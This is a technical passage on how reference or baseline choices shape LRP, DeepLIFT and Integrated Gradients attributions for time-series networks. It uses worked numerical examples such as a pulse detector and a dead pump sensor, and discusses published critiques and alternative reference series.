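All four formulas contain the factor aⱼ, which in the first layer is the input value. An input of zero therefore always gets zero relevance, a problem that Mamalakis and colleagues call "ignorant to zero input". In a channel that records whether a heat pump is on (1) or off (0), only the "on" readings can get relevance and appear in the heatmap, and swapping the codes would reverse this. To avoid the problem, a DeepLIFT user can change the reference, but an LRP user has to recode the data or use another kind of rule in the first layer.

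### When LRP equals gradient × input or DeepLIFT

The attribution method gradient × input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε, when ε is small enough to neglect, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule have the same form. The three methods differ only in the slope they use at each nonlinear function σ and in the factor they apply at the input.

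| Method | Slope at each nonlinear function | Factor at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | σ′(z) | xᵢ |
| LRP-0 | σ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (σ(z) − σ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − rᵢ |

For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals the gradient, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions in the network, LRP-0 is therefore gradient × input and has the saturation problem that DeepLIFT was meant to solve. In the earlier example, the output stops rising when x₁ + x₂ reaches 1. A ReLU network can compute this output as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), LRP-0 assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias and nothing to either input.

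LRP's slope is also DeepLIFT's slope with z⁰ = 0 and σ(z⁰) = 0. An all-zeros reference produces those values at every neuron only if the network has no additive biases and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, as ReLU and tanh do. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference under these two conditions. The pulse detector has a bias, which makes z⁰ = −1, so DeepLIFT's slope is 2/3 while LRP-0's is 1. Most trained networks also have biases, so users can't assume that the two methods agree.

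The sigmoid fails the second condition, since it equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01 its gradient is about 0.25, but the ratio σ(z)/z is about 50. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid functions, because most of the relevance went to a few inputs. These proofs also don't extend to every rule. Koenen and Wright note that some variants of LRP and DeepLIFT don't count as gradient-based.

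### Adding 10 to every time step

Because the detector's weights add up to zero, adding the same number to every time step changes neither z nor the output. The table shows the input scores for the original window, the window raised by 10, and the window with its mean of 2 subtracted. The output is 2 in all three cases.

| Method | (1, 3, 2) | (11, 13, 12) | (−1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−1, 6, −2) | (−11, 26, −12) | (1, 2, 0) |
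| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (−0.25, 3, −0.5) | (−0.79, 3.71, −0.86) | (0.5, 2, 0) |
| LRP-α1β0 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0.67, 1.33, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, zeros | (−0.67, 4, −1.33) | (−7.33, 17.33, −8) | (0.67, 1.33, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, window's mean | (0.67, 1.33, 0) | (0.67, 1.33, 0) | (0.67, 1.33, 0) |

Raising every reading in the window by 10 makes LRP-0's scores several times larger, but they still add up to 3 because the large positive and negative scores cancel. The scores now mostly measure how far each reading is above zero. Zero-reference DeepLIFT has the same problem, but mean-reference DeepLIFT doesn't, because the window's mean also rises by 10.

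Negative inputs can make the α1β0 rule credit the peak's neighbors instead of the peak. If we lower the original window by 10, to (−9, −7, −8), the two neighbors get 1.06 and 0.94 and the peak gets nothing, because a negative reading times a negative weight is a positive contribution. Montavon and colleagues derived this rule for inputs that can't be negative, such as the activations of ReLUs. Standardized sensor readings are negative about half the time, so the rule is a poor choice for the first layer of a network that takes them.

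The user's preprocessing therefore determines LRP's reference. Standardizing each channel, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, puts zero at the training mean. Rescaling to the range 0 to 1 puts zero at the channel's minimum, and rescaling to −1 to 1 puts it halfway between the minimum and the maximum. Multiplying a channel by a constant, as in converting meters to centimeters, doesn't move zero, and LRP-0 gives the same scores if the channel's weights are divided by the same constant.

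Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, think a variable near its mean should get little attribution once the inputs are normalized. They add that the mean may be a state the system never reaches. Centering also doesn't make LRP-0 equivalent to DeepLIFT with the mean as its reference. In the last column of the table, LRP-0 gives (1, 2, 0) and DeepLIFT gives (0.67, 1.33, 0), because the bias still makes their slopes differ.

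### Input invariance

Most neurons' weights don't add up to zero, but changing the bias can cancel an input offset for any neuron. If we add a vector m to every input and lower each first-layer bias by Σ wᵢmᵢ, every z stays the same, and so does everything after it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this construction to propose a requirement called input invariance, which says that a transformation of the data that doesn't affect the model shouldn't affect the explanation.

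The test used handwritten digits and a network of three ReLU layers. One version of the network took pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other took the same pixels lowered by 1, with its biases adjusted so that both made identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy. Plain gradients were the same for both versions, but gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference each gave different heatmaps for the two. Integrated Gradients with a black image as its reference was unaffected, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data.

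Kindermans and colleagues then solved for an offset m that made the gradient × input heatmap of one digit show a hand-drawn cat. They limited the offset to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the LRP heatmap, and even in the Integrated Gradients heatmap with a black reference, because subtracting a uniform black image does not remove the cat-shaped offset.

It is debatable whether this is a failure of the methods. In the lowered data, zero means white, so LRP compares the digit with a white page instead of a black one, and white strokes get no relevance. Both heatmaps are correct for their own comparison, as both temperature scores were in the Celsius and Fahrenheit example, but they can mislead a reader who doesn't know that the comparison has changed. Users of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can fix this by adding m to the reference too. All the activations,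 and therefore the scores, are then the same as before. LRP-0 has no reference to adjust, so its user has to remove the offset from the data.

Kindermans and colleagues say that normalizing the data would undo these offsets but wouldn't protect against every transformation. They worry more about audio and language than about images, because anyone can see that a cat doesn't belong in an explanation of a digit. The effect of a sensor's miscalibrated zero point would be less obvious in a heatmap.

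### A root point at every neuron

Montavon and colleagues tried to derive the propagation rules from a theory instead of picking them by trial and error. The theory, deep Taylor decomposition, starts from the Taylor approximation, which estimates a function near a point x̃ from its value and slopes there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

If f(x̃) = 0, x̃ is called a root point, and the terms of the sum divide the output f(x) among the inputs. The root point serves as a reference and should be close to the actual input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, for which a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out.

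Searching for a root point of a whole network is slow and may fail, so deep Taylor decomposition finds a separate one for each neuron. The roots of a ReLU neuron are the inputs at which Σ wᵢx̃ᵢ + b = 0, the threshold for switching on. There are infinitely many, and each propagation rule corresponds to a different way of getting from x to one of them. Here are three for the pulse detector and the window (1, 3, 2).

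| Rule | How it finds the root point | Root point | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Takes the shortest path | (1.33, 2.33, 2.33) | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) |
| α1β0, also called z⁺ | Shrinks the inputs with positive weights | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| zᴮ, for readings from 0 to 5 | Moves toward (5, 0, 5), the allowed window least like a pulse | (1.62, 2.54, 2.46) | (0.62, 0.92, 0.46) |

The attributions in each row are the weights multiplied by the distances from the root point. For α1β0, the implicit reference is the same window with its peak lowered until the detector's output reaches zero. This is a sensible reference, and perhaps better than many users would have chosen by hand.

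But another neuron can have a different root point. For the level detector v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3), which has only positive weights, α1β0 shrinks all three readings to reach the root point (0.5, 1.5, 1). In a network with both detectors, LRP would compare the window with (1, 2, 2) in one neuron and (0.5, 1.5, 1) in the other. Deeper neurons have root points made of activations instead of readings. So there is generally no single series that an LRP user could plot and label as the reference.

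The w² and zᴮ rules don't multiply by the input, so they can give relevance to a reading of zero. The w² rule divides relevance by squared weights, wᵢ²/Σw², and ignores offsets entirely. The zᴮ rule, which Montavon and colleagues designed for pixels, uses the lowest and highest allowed values lᵢ and hᵢ:

Rᵢ ∝ xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻,

where wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. Its scores survive an offset if the limits move with the data. For a time series, the operating range of each sensor could supply the limits.

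The w² rule ignores offsets, but its results depend on units. For the wear index, 0.5 × temperature + 4 × vibration, at the reading of 60 °C and 5 mm/s, the rule gives vibration 49.2 of the 50 points. If we record vibration in micrometers per second, its weight falls from 4 to 0.004, and temperature gets almost all 50. This happens because the rule follows the shortest path to a root, and which path is shortest depends on how we scale a degree relative to a millimeter per second, which no physical fact determines. The problem matters more for a window with ten different sensors than for pixels, which share one scale.

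All three rules also give only positive scores when the relevance they divide is positive and the inputs are in the range each rule assumes. Montavon and colleagues wanted this because they assumed that nothing in the image counts against the detected object. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption didn't hold for their image and text tasks. It is hard to defend in forecasting, where a cold front and strong sunshine can push the temperature in opposite directions.

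### Sixt and Landgraf's criticism

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the theory doesn't support the rules. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same neurons stay on, called a linear region. The Taylor terms are exact only if the root point is in the same linear region as the input. These regions can be tiny in a deep network, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region.

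An all-zeros root point often violates this condition. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would be a root. Sixt and Landgraf respond with a layer whose biases are −1. Its output at the origin is 0, but so is its gradient, so any input that switches a neuron on is in a different region from the origin. The pulse detector, with its bias of −1, is such a neuron. A Taylor expansion around zero would give all three readings a score of zero, whereas LRP-0 gives them (−1, 6, −2).

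Sixt and Landgraf also checked the root points of several rules in a small untrained network with three layers and ten inputs, using 1,000 random inputs. For every rule, some root points lay outside the input's region. In some cases the root point had the same network output as the input, so the difference between them explained nothing. An untrained network is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but they only needed one counterexample, and they expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks.

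Their other argument concerns how the root point depends on the input. If the root point stays constant when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x̃, which is hardly more than gradient × input. If it moves with the input, the formula also depends on how it moves, and a suitable choice of that movement can produce any explanation.

Sixt reported in 2020 that heatmaps from the α1β0 rule hardly depend on a network's deeper layers. Arras and colleagues then defended the rule, finding that it marked the right objects in artificial scenes about which a network answered questions. They suggested that the problem might mainly affect very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf later trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one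 left the heatmap looking the same. On a heartbeat classifier, a user could run this check in a minute by explaining "normal" and "arrhythmia" for the same recording. Sixt and Landgraf describe a partial fix that uses α1β0 in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. The heatmap then changes with the class, though it still doesn't depend on the later convolutional layers.

The criticism weakens the justification for LRP more than its arithmetic. At a single neuron, the rule still compares the input with a root point such as (1, 2, 2), but it no longer follows that the finished heatmap compares the window with some neutral version of itself. The closeness to Shapley values that Letzgus and colleagues describe doesn't depend on deep Taylor decomposition, so it could still support LRP-γ, but users would have to check that closeness empirically on their own model.

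### Is the reference zero, or does the rule decide?

Mamalakis and colleagues say LRP uses a zero baseline unless someone modifies it, while Higgs and colleagues say the formulation or propagation rule effectively determines the reference. The two descriptions agree for LRP-0 and LRP-ε in a ReLU network. Each LRP-0 score is the gradient times the input's difference from zero, and LRP-ε gives almost the same scores when ε is small.

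Even for LRP-0, the term "zero baseline" is misleading because it suggests that the scores add up to f(x) − f(0), as DeepLIFT's would with a zero reference. LRP-0 measures each input from zero but never runs the network on an all-zero input. For the pulse detector, f(x) − f(0) is 2, but LRP-0's input scores add up to 3 because the bias also receives relevance.

For the other rules, the description by Higgs and colleagues is better. The α1β0 rule gives a zero input zero relevance, but adding 10 to the window left its scores unchanged, so it does not compare the input with a fixed zero. In the weather-like system that Higgs and colleagues studied, gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP-ε and LRP-γ but only 0.68 with α1β0. Reporting only "LRP, zero baseline" therefore leaves out the rule, the treatment of biases and the scaling of the data, all of which affect the comparison.

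### Gates

The rules above divide relevance among the terms of a sum, so the products in an LSTM's gates need a separate rule. In the earlier example, the gate was 0.8 and the signal 3, for a product of 2.4. Gradient × input assigns 2.4 to each, which adds up to twice the product. In 2017, Arras and colleagues proposed assigning all of the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, which conserves the total.

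This convention also has an implicit reference, in which the signal is zero and the gate stays at 0.8. The 2.4 given to the signal is the change in the product from that reference. DeepLIFT in Captum instead compared both factors with their reference values and gave 1 to the signal and 1.2 to the gate. If an early spike in a series matters only because it opens a gate for later readings, LRP credits the later readings and gives the spike nothing for opening the gate.

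As a side benefit, no relevance has to pass through the gate's sigmoid, where the ratio σ(z)/z causes problems. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that LRP has given interesting results on LSTMs with an adjusted rule for products and without the problematic functions. They add that these changes break the link with a modified gradient, so the equivalences proved above no longer apply.

### A reference value for forecasts

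In classification, zero often marks the boundary between two classes, but it has no special meaning in a forecast of 41,000 megawatts. Letzgus and colleagues warn that if LRP divides the whole forecast among the inputs, coarse, uninteresting effects can dominate the explanation, such as the fact that a country uses electricity at all. They advise against applying classification methods to regression without changes.

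Letzgus and colleagues propose making the reference value explicit. The user picks an output level y_ref, such as yesterday's demand at the same hour, and asks for an explanation of f(x) − y_ref in the unit of the forecast. They demonstrate the approach on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs and on one that predicts the energy of molecules.

A reference value is less specific than a reference input, because different inputs can produce the same value. It fixes the total number of points to attribute, but not how to divide them among the inputs. For example, the wear index is 50 at 60 °C and 5 mm/s. Using usual running as the reference, where the index is 37, gave 1 point to temperature and 12 to vibration. The index is also 37 at 34 °C and 5 mm/s, but using that reference gives all 13 points to temperature.

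Subtracting 37 from the model's output isn't enough. LRP-0 would still give 30 to temperature and 20 to vibration, and the −37 would go to the bias. If the rule leaves out biases, it gives 7.8 and 5.2, which have the right sum but keep the 3:2 ratio from the comparison with zero.

Letzgus and colleagues therefore restructure the network before they apply LRP. We can see what such a change has to achieve from the last layer of a forecaster, which is usually linear. For any set of activations ãₖ that would make the network output y_ref,

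f(x) − y_ref = Σ wₖ(aₖ − ãₖ).

Starting the backward pass from these terms instead of from wₖaₖ introduces the reference value before the relevance reaches the inputs. A neuron then passes back no relevance if it is as active as it would be for yesterday's demand. But if the layers below still use LRP-0, a reading of zero still gets zero relevance. Comparing today's readings with yesterday's, and not just the two demands, requires a method that accepts a whole series as its reference.

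## References available for a time series

A DeepLIFT user can pick from about ten kinds of reference series, such as yesterday's readings. An LRP user has less choice and can mainly change the comparison by shifting the data or switching to another propagation rule.

### Why images are a poor guide

All-zeros references became popular in image research, where a black image easily stands for "nothing there". Ancona and colleagues also find zero reasonable because the class scores for an all-zeros input are often near zero, even in networks with biases, though they still call the choice arbitrary.

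The meaning of a zero in a recorded series depends on the measurement. In a power meter or a count of events, it means that nothing happened. On an outdoor thermometer it means a cold day, but on the temperature sensor of a pump running at 58 °C it means a broken cable. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* gives the example of a resting brain, whose activity is rarely flat at zero. The problem is worse in a window with ten channels, because an all-zeros reference combines ten such meanings. It might represent a pump that is freezing, has no pressure and is switched off.

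The order of a time series also limits which references are plausible. Temperatures a minute apart are nearly equal, so a reference can have a realistic value at every step and still be a series that no sensor would record. Photographers usually put the object in the middle, but software often cuts windows from a long recording at arbitrary points, so two windows of the same heart can start at different moments of the beat.

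### The dead sensor

Suppose a network monitors a pump using one day of hourly readings from several sensors at a time. The temperature sensor normally reads about 58 °C. Its cable breaks, the readings drop to 0, and the network raises an alarm. The explanation should mark the temperature channel, but DeepLIFT can give a reading of 0 a nonzero score only where the reference isn't 0.

| Reference | Construction | Dead all day | Dead from noon |
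|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in raw data | 0 at every step | No score | No score |
| Training mean | The channel's mean over the training set, at every step | Can score | Can score |
| Window's own mean | The channel's mean over this window, at every step | No score | Can score, but so can the healthy morning |
| Smoothed window | A moving average of this window | No score | Only near noon |
| Shuffled window | This window's readings in random order | No score | At about half of the dead steps |
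| Noise | Random values with the training mean and variance | Can score | Can score |
| Class average | The mean of all normal training windows, step by step | Can score | Can score |
| Typical normal recording | One real window from a healthy pump | Can score | Can score |
| Nearest recording of another class | The most similar training window with a different label | Only if its sensor worked | Only if its sensor worked |
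| Same hours a day earlier | Yesterday's window | Only if the sensor worked yesterday | Only if the sensor worked yesterday |

The window's own mean, the smoothed window and the shuffled window all fail when the sensor is dead all day, because they copy the fault into the reference. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) calls such references dynamic because they can differ between observations, and calls a reference static if it is the same for every observation. When comparing heatmaps for two windows x and x′, the totals differ by exactly f(x) − f(x′) if the reference is static, but with dynamic references the difference also depends on the model's outputs for the two references.

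If the reference allows the dead channel a nonzero score, that score can be very large. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), a constant reference may underrate inputs close to it and overrate inputs far from it. If the pump's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a dead reading lies 29 standard deviations below the training mean, so even a small multiplier produces a large score. The score is still a correct share of the difference in output, but the other channels would look almost white on a heatmap.

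No choice of reference helps if the training data included no dead sensors. A dead sensor then puts the input outside the training distribution, and the alarm that DeepLIFT divides among the inputs may be arbitrary. Preprocessing can also erase the fault. Some users standardize each window with its own mean and standard deviation. A channel that reads 0 all day has a standard deviation of 0, so software typically returns zeros, as it would for a healthy channel that never changed. Removing broken channels before training avoids both problems. Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, did this with three of the 40 pressure sensors on their model of a wind turbine blade.

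### Zeros and means

An all-zeros reference in raw data removes the whole signal, including each channel's level. It suits data from a meter or counter, where someone may well want to know what the recorded activity added to the output.

As with LRP, standardizing over the training set moves zero to the training mean. Standardizing each window separately moves it to that window's mean. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2025) points out that the second practice is common and makes zero a poor reference for the very data where it was meaningful. For example, if an appliance uses (0, 0, 4, 0) kW in four successive hours, the standardized series is (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58). The idle hours now differ from a zero reference, so they can receive nonzero scores. The paper shows DeepLIFT heatmaps with such scores at times when the device was idle.

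Franz and colleagues compare three references and describe the all-zeros one as ambient air pressure. But they standardize each window before the network receives it, so unless they also converted the reference, the zeros represent the window's average pressure.

In Nixtla's forecasting library, Integrated Gradients uses a reference of zeros by default. In a tutorial example with airline passengers, the model's forecast is 418.6 and its output for the reference is 396.2, so the scores explain only the difference of 22.4. The model rescales each window internally, so the zeros probably stand for a typical level rather than two years without passengers, which should not produce a forecast of 396. The tutorial's plot labels 396.2 as an expected value, which suggests an average over many series, but it is the output for a single reference.

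The training mean is a natural choice for asking why the output differs from what average conditions would give. It removes all variation over time and everything particular to this window. For an on/off channel, the mean might be 0.3, a state that doesn't exist. If a sensor freezes at its training mean of 58 °C, it matches the reference at every step and scores zero, even if the network raised the alarm because the usual fluctuations had stopped. The mean can also go out of date. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) argues that in data that keep arriving, what counts as missing information may change, so the comparison value may need updating. For example, the average household load of 2019 no longer represents average conditions well once many homes have solar panels.

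Using the window's own mean as the reference keeps each channel's level and removes only the changes within the window, so the scores measure what those changes contributed. If a pump runs at a steady 70 °C all day and the network raises an alarm because of the heat, the temperature channel gets a score of zero.

### Smoothed, shuffled and random series

A moving average of the series, used as the reference, keeps slow trends and flattens short events, so the scores show what the fast changes contributed to the output. Some of each event remains in the reference. For example, a three-step average turns (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). The steps on either side of the pulse are then below their reference values and can receive scores, although nothing happened there.

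Shuffling, which removes only the order, works for DNA because a shuffled sequence still looks like DNA. Sensor readings, however, usually change gradually. To see the problem, slide the pulse detector from earlier along a longer window and add up its outputs:

f(x) = Σ ReLU(−xₜ₋₁ + 2xₜ − xₜ₊₁ − 1), summed over all steps t except the first and last.

For the steady rise (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), this network outputs 0. For the same readings shuffled into the order (3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 4), it outputs 13, because 6 and 5 now stand between much lower values. With the shuffled series as the reference, DeepLIFT would explain why the output for the rise is 13 lower than the output for a jagged series that is not neutral. Shuffling whole hours or days instead of single readings would keep most of the gradual changes but add a jump at each boundary.

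Random noise has the same weakness. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients with two references to explain a network that detects depression from brain recordings. One reference is all zeros, representing complete absence of a signal. The other is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, meant to keep the general statistics of a recording while disrupting its patterns in time. But the noise matches only two of those statistics. If the software draws every value independently, the noise contains all frequencies equally, unlike a brain recording, so the network may respond to it unpredictably.

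Another option is to replace only the latest reading and keep the earlier ones. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) presents a variant of Integrated Gradients that does this after cutting the series off at step t. It measures what the latest reading added to the history, which suits an alarm that updates every minute. When this is repeated for every t, the reference changes each time, and the method also rescales the results, so the scores no longer add up to one difference in output.

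*TIMING* (2025) replaces randomly chosen segments with zeros and keeps the rest. It does this because Integrated Gradients, when it starts from an all-zeros reference, only uses scaled-down copies of the input, such as 0.5x, as intermediate series. These copies have the same shape as the input, so Integrated Gradients never tests what happens when the pattern breaks. DeepLIFT doesn't run the network on intermediate series, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. However, a segment of zeros in a channel that reads 58 °C creates a sudden drop and a sudden rise at its edges, and the network may react to those.

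### Real recordings and the problem of timing

A real recording avoids implausible values because a sensor produced it. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use a recording of a person sitting as the reference for a network that recognizes physical activities, such as walking or running, from heart recordings. They reject zeros because no state of the body makes a heart recording zero throughout, and because cardiologists judge a recording by how it deviates from a normal one. With the sitting reference, the attributions describe how exertion changes the heartbeat.

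The difficulty is that the same event can occur at different times in different recordings. In this example, the network that adds up pulse detectors receives seven-step windows that are zero except for one pulse of height 3. The input has its pulse at step 2, and five training recordings have theirs at steps 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The network outputs 5 for all six windows. The table gives the DeepLIFT scores under the Rescale rule. Steps 1 and 7 always score zero.

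| Reference | Output at reference | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the five recordings | 0 | +4.44 | +0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Recording with its pulse at step 5 | 5 | +5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| The same recording, shifted to line up | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five recordings, scores averaged | 5 | +3.33 | −0.33 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

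The average of the five recordings is (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0), a flat stretch without a pulse. The network outputs 0 for it, although it outputs 5 for each of the recordings averaged. Someone who chooses this class average as a "typical pulse" therefore gets a "no pulse" reference. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the same effect in photographs, where objects in different places average out to a nearly uniform image. If the windows all start at the same point of the heartbeat or the day, the average keeps its shape, and using it as the reference shows what is unusual about this window for its class. The average still smooths away whatever varies between recordings.

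With a single real recording as the reference, the heatmap gives step 5 a score of −5. The input is zero there, and the score comes entirely from the pulse in the reference. A reader can't know this without seeing the reference next to the heatmap.

Getnet and colleagues deal with this by shifting the reference. For each shift within one heartbeat, they multiply the resting recording and the input step by step and add up the products, then keep the shift with the largest sum. This can align one beat, but not a whole window when the heart rates differ. A resting person's beats at 60 per minute are 1 second apart, and a runner's at 150 per minute are 0.4 seconds apart. If their first beats coincide, the runner's second beat comes 0.6 seconds before the resting person's.

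The alignment may also affect Getnet and colleagues' main finding. They report low scores for the tall spike in each heartbeat and high scores for the smaller waves before and after it, and conclude that exertion changes the spike least. But the sum of products is largest when the tall spikes coincide, so the input and reference differ little there. They give no numerical comparison with an unshifted reference, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the heart rather than the alignment.

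Shifting the reference is a problem when timing matters. In the fourth row of the table, the aligned reference is identical to the input, so every score is zero. If the diagnosis were that the pulse came too early, the scores would not show it.

For a classifier, the reference can also be the nearest training recording from another class. The aim is a small, specific contrast, such as between an abnormal heartbeat and the normal one most like it. *GANMEX* argues that in data with many dimensions, even the nearest neighbor is often far away. Shifts in time also make the search less reliable. By Euclidean distance, the window with its pulse at step 2 is 3 units from an empty window and 4.24 from the window with its pulse at step 5, so the search ranks the empty window as more similar than the one with the later pulse.

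One could instead construct the missing neighbor. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, sets three conditions: the classifier should find almost no evidence for the class in the reference, the reference should be a plausible recording, and it should be close to the input. A clinically normal variant of the patient's own recording would meet all three, while an all-zeros reference often meets only the first. However, another model has to generate the variant, and that model's mistakes become part of the explanation. Other proposals include a prototype for each class and, in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), a reference on the classifier's decision boundary.

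### Yesterday and last week

Forecasting has no opposite class to draw a reference from, but an earlier window of the same series can be used instead. If the reference is the window from 24 hours earlier, summation-to-delta makes the scores add up to today's forecast minus yesterday's, in megawatts or degrees. The comparison removes the daily cycle that the two windows share. A reference from a week earlier also removes the difference between weekdays and weekends.

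The daily cycle matters because the same value can be low at one hour and high at another. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) finds that in electricity forecasts the same past load gets a higher score at night than during the day. Suppose the load at 3 a.m. is 45,000 MW, the usual load at that hour is 38,000 MW and the training mean is 50,000 MW. The load is 5,000 MW below the training mean but 7,000 MW above a reference from the same hour on an ordinary day. An operator who wants to know why tonight is unusual needs the same-hour reference.

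Yesterday may itself have been unusual. If a storm cut demand yesterday, its effect appears in today's heatmap with the opposite sign, like the pulse at step 5. Holidays and clock changes cause similar problems. A sensor that failed two days ago no longer differs from its reference, because yesterday's readings were already faulty.

Banks make this kind of comparison when a forecast of credit losses changes from one run to the next. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, compare ways of dividing the change among loan data, economic scenarios and other inputs, with the earlier run as the reference. They warn that Shapley values need runs that mix old and new inputs, and that some mixtures are invalid, for instance when the new model version can't take the old data as input. DeepLIFT needs only the two complete runs, but both must use the same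 network, so it can't explain a forecast change caused by retraining the model.

Another option is a reference that produces an ordinary forecast. *Global Extreme Heat Forecasting Using Neural Weather Models* (2022) draws a straight line between the lowest and highest values of every input and picks the point where the forecast is closest to the long-term climate average. The scores then explain the departure from normal weather, which is what interests a heat-wave forecaster. However, the reference itself may be strange weather, because it sets every variable to the same fraction of its range.

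### Averaging over many references

When no single reference is an obvious choice, users often average the scores over K references, as Deep SHAP does. For Shapley values, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls the version with one reference Baseline Shapley and the version with references drawn from a distribution Random Baseline Shapley. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that averaging makes the result depend less on any one reference. In the last row of the pulse table, averaging shrinks the misleading −5 at step 5 to −1 but also spreads negative scores over steps 3 to 6.

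If the references are a random sample, the standard error of an averaged score is s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of that input's score across the K references. With s = 2 points, the standard error is 0.28 for K = 50 and 0.09 for K = 500. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, used 50 random samples for the averaged form of DeepLIFT, on maps of brain activity rather than time series. If the software stores the activations, the network processes each reference only once, but each pair of input and reference still needs its own backward pass. Explaining 10,000 windows with 500 references therefore takes 5 million backward passes.

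The standard error measures only the variation from randomly sampling the references, not whether they suit the question. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses a form of Deep SHAP with 500 training samples chosen to cover all seasons and temperatures. The explanation for a January evening therefore partly describes how January differs from July, which the operator already knows. Using 500 January evenings instead would give a similar standard error, but the explanation would describe how that evening differs from other January evenings.

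An average over references can also hide disagreement between them. For the window (1, 3, 2) and the single pulse detector, the first reading scored −0.67 against zeros and +0.67 against the window's mean. The reading matters in both comparisons, but the opposite signs cancel and the average is 0, the same score as a reading with no effect on the output. Thomas and colleagues average over a zero reference and a dataset mean for Integrated Gradients. Printing s next to each averaged score would reveal such cases. If the references fall into groups, such as summer and winter, separate averages are easier to interpret than one for both.

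### Changing the series instead of the reference

Rezaei and Liu take another approach and rewrite the series so that zero means something. They call each way of writing it an explanation space. If F turns a series x into z = F(x), and F can be reversed, then a network f trained on x can be explained through z by putting the reverse step in front of it:

g(z) = f(F⁻¹(z)).

The network needs no retraining, because g(z) and f(x) are always equal. In addition to two spaces based on frequencies, Rezaei and Liu propose two that address the reference problem. Min-zero space subtracts the window's lowest value from every reading and stores that value as an extra number. Difference space keeps the first reading and replaces each later one with its change from the previous step. A heart recording in difference space is near zero between beats, whatever its original level.

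Here is the pulse detector again, with the window (1, 3, 2) and zeros as the reference in each space.

| Space | Window in this space | DeepLIFT scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | (1, 3, 2) | (−0.67, +4, −1.33) | 2 |
| Min-zero | (0, 2, 1), minimum 1 | (0, +2.67, −0.67), minimum 0 | 2 |
| Difference | (1, +2, −1) | (0, +1.33, +0.67) | 2 |

The scores in difference space are easy to read, since the rise of 2 contributed 1.33 points and the fall of 1 contributed 0.67. Adding 10 to every reading changes only the first number, so these scores stay the same.

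The sum is 2 in all three rows because zeros in difference space, min-zero space and the frequency spaces all turn back into an all-zeros series. The network therefore still compares the window with that same series, and only the division of the points changes. Someone who wants a different comparison, say with a flat line at the window's minimum, still has to enter that minimum as the extra number in the reference.

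Changing the space can also move a score to an unexpected input. For the level detector ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3), difference space gives 1.5 of the 3 points to the first reading, which now sets the level of the whole window. Min-zero space gives the same 1.5 to the stored minimum. If the pump's sensor fails at noon, difference space can mark the drop but not the hours of failure after it. If the sensor is dead all day, every raw difference is zero and nothing gets a score, as before.

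Rezaei and Liu tested nine attribution methods on eight datasets. They set all inputs with non-negligible scores to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. For DeepLIFT and a convolutional network on one set of heartbeats, the class changed in 4% of cases in the time version and in 100% in difference space. This gap isn't decisive, because the test alters the series more in difference space. Every reading there is the sum of all changes up to that point, so deleting one change moves all later readings. For example, deleting the rise from 1 to 3 in (1, 3, 2) leaves (1, 1, 0).

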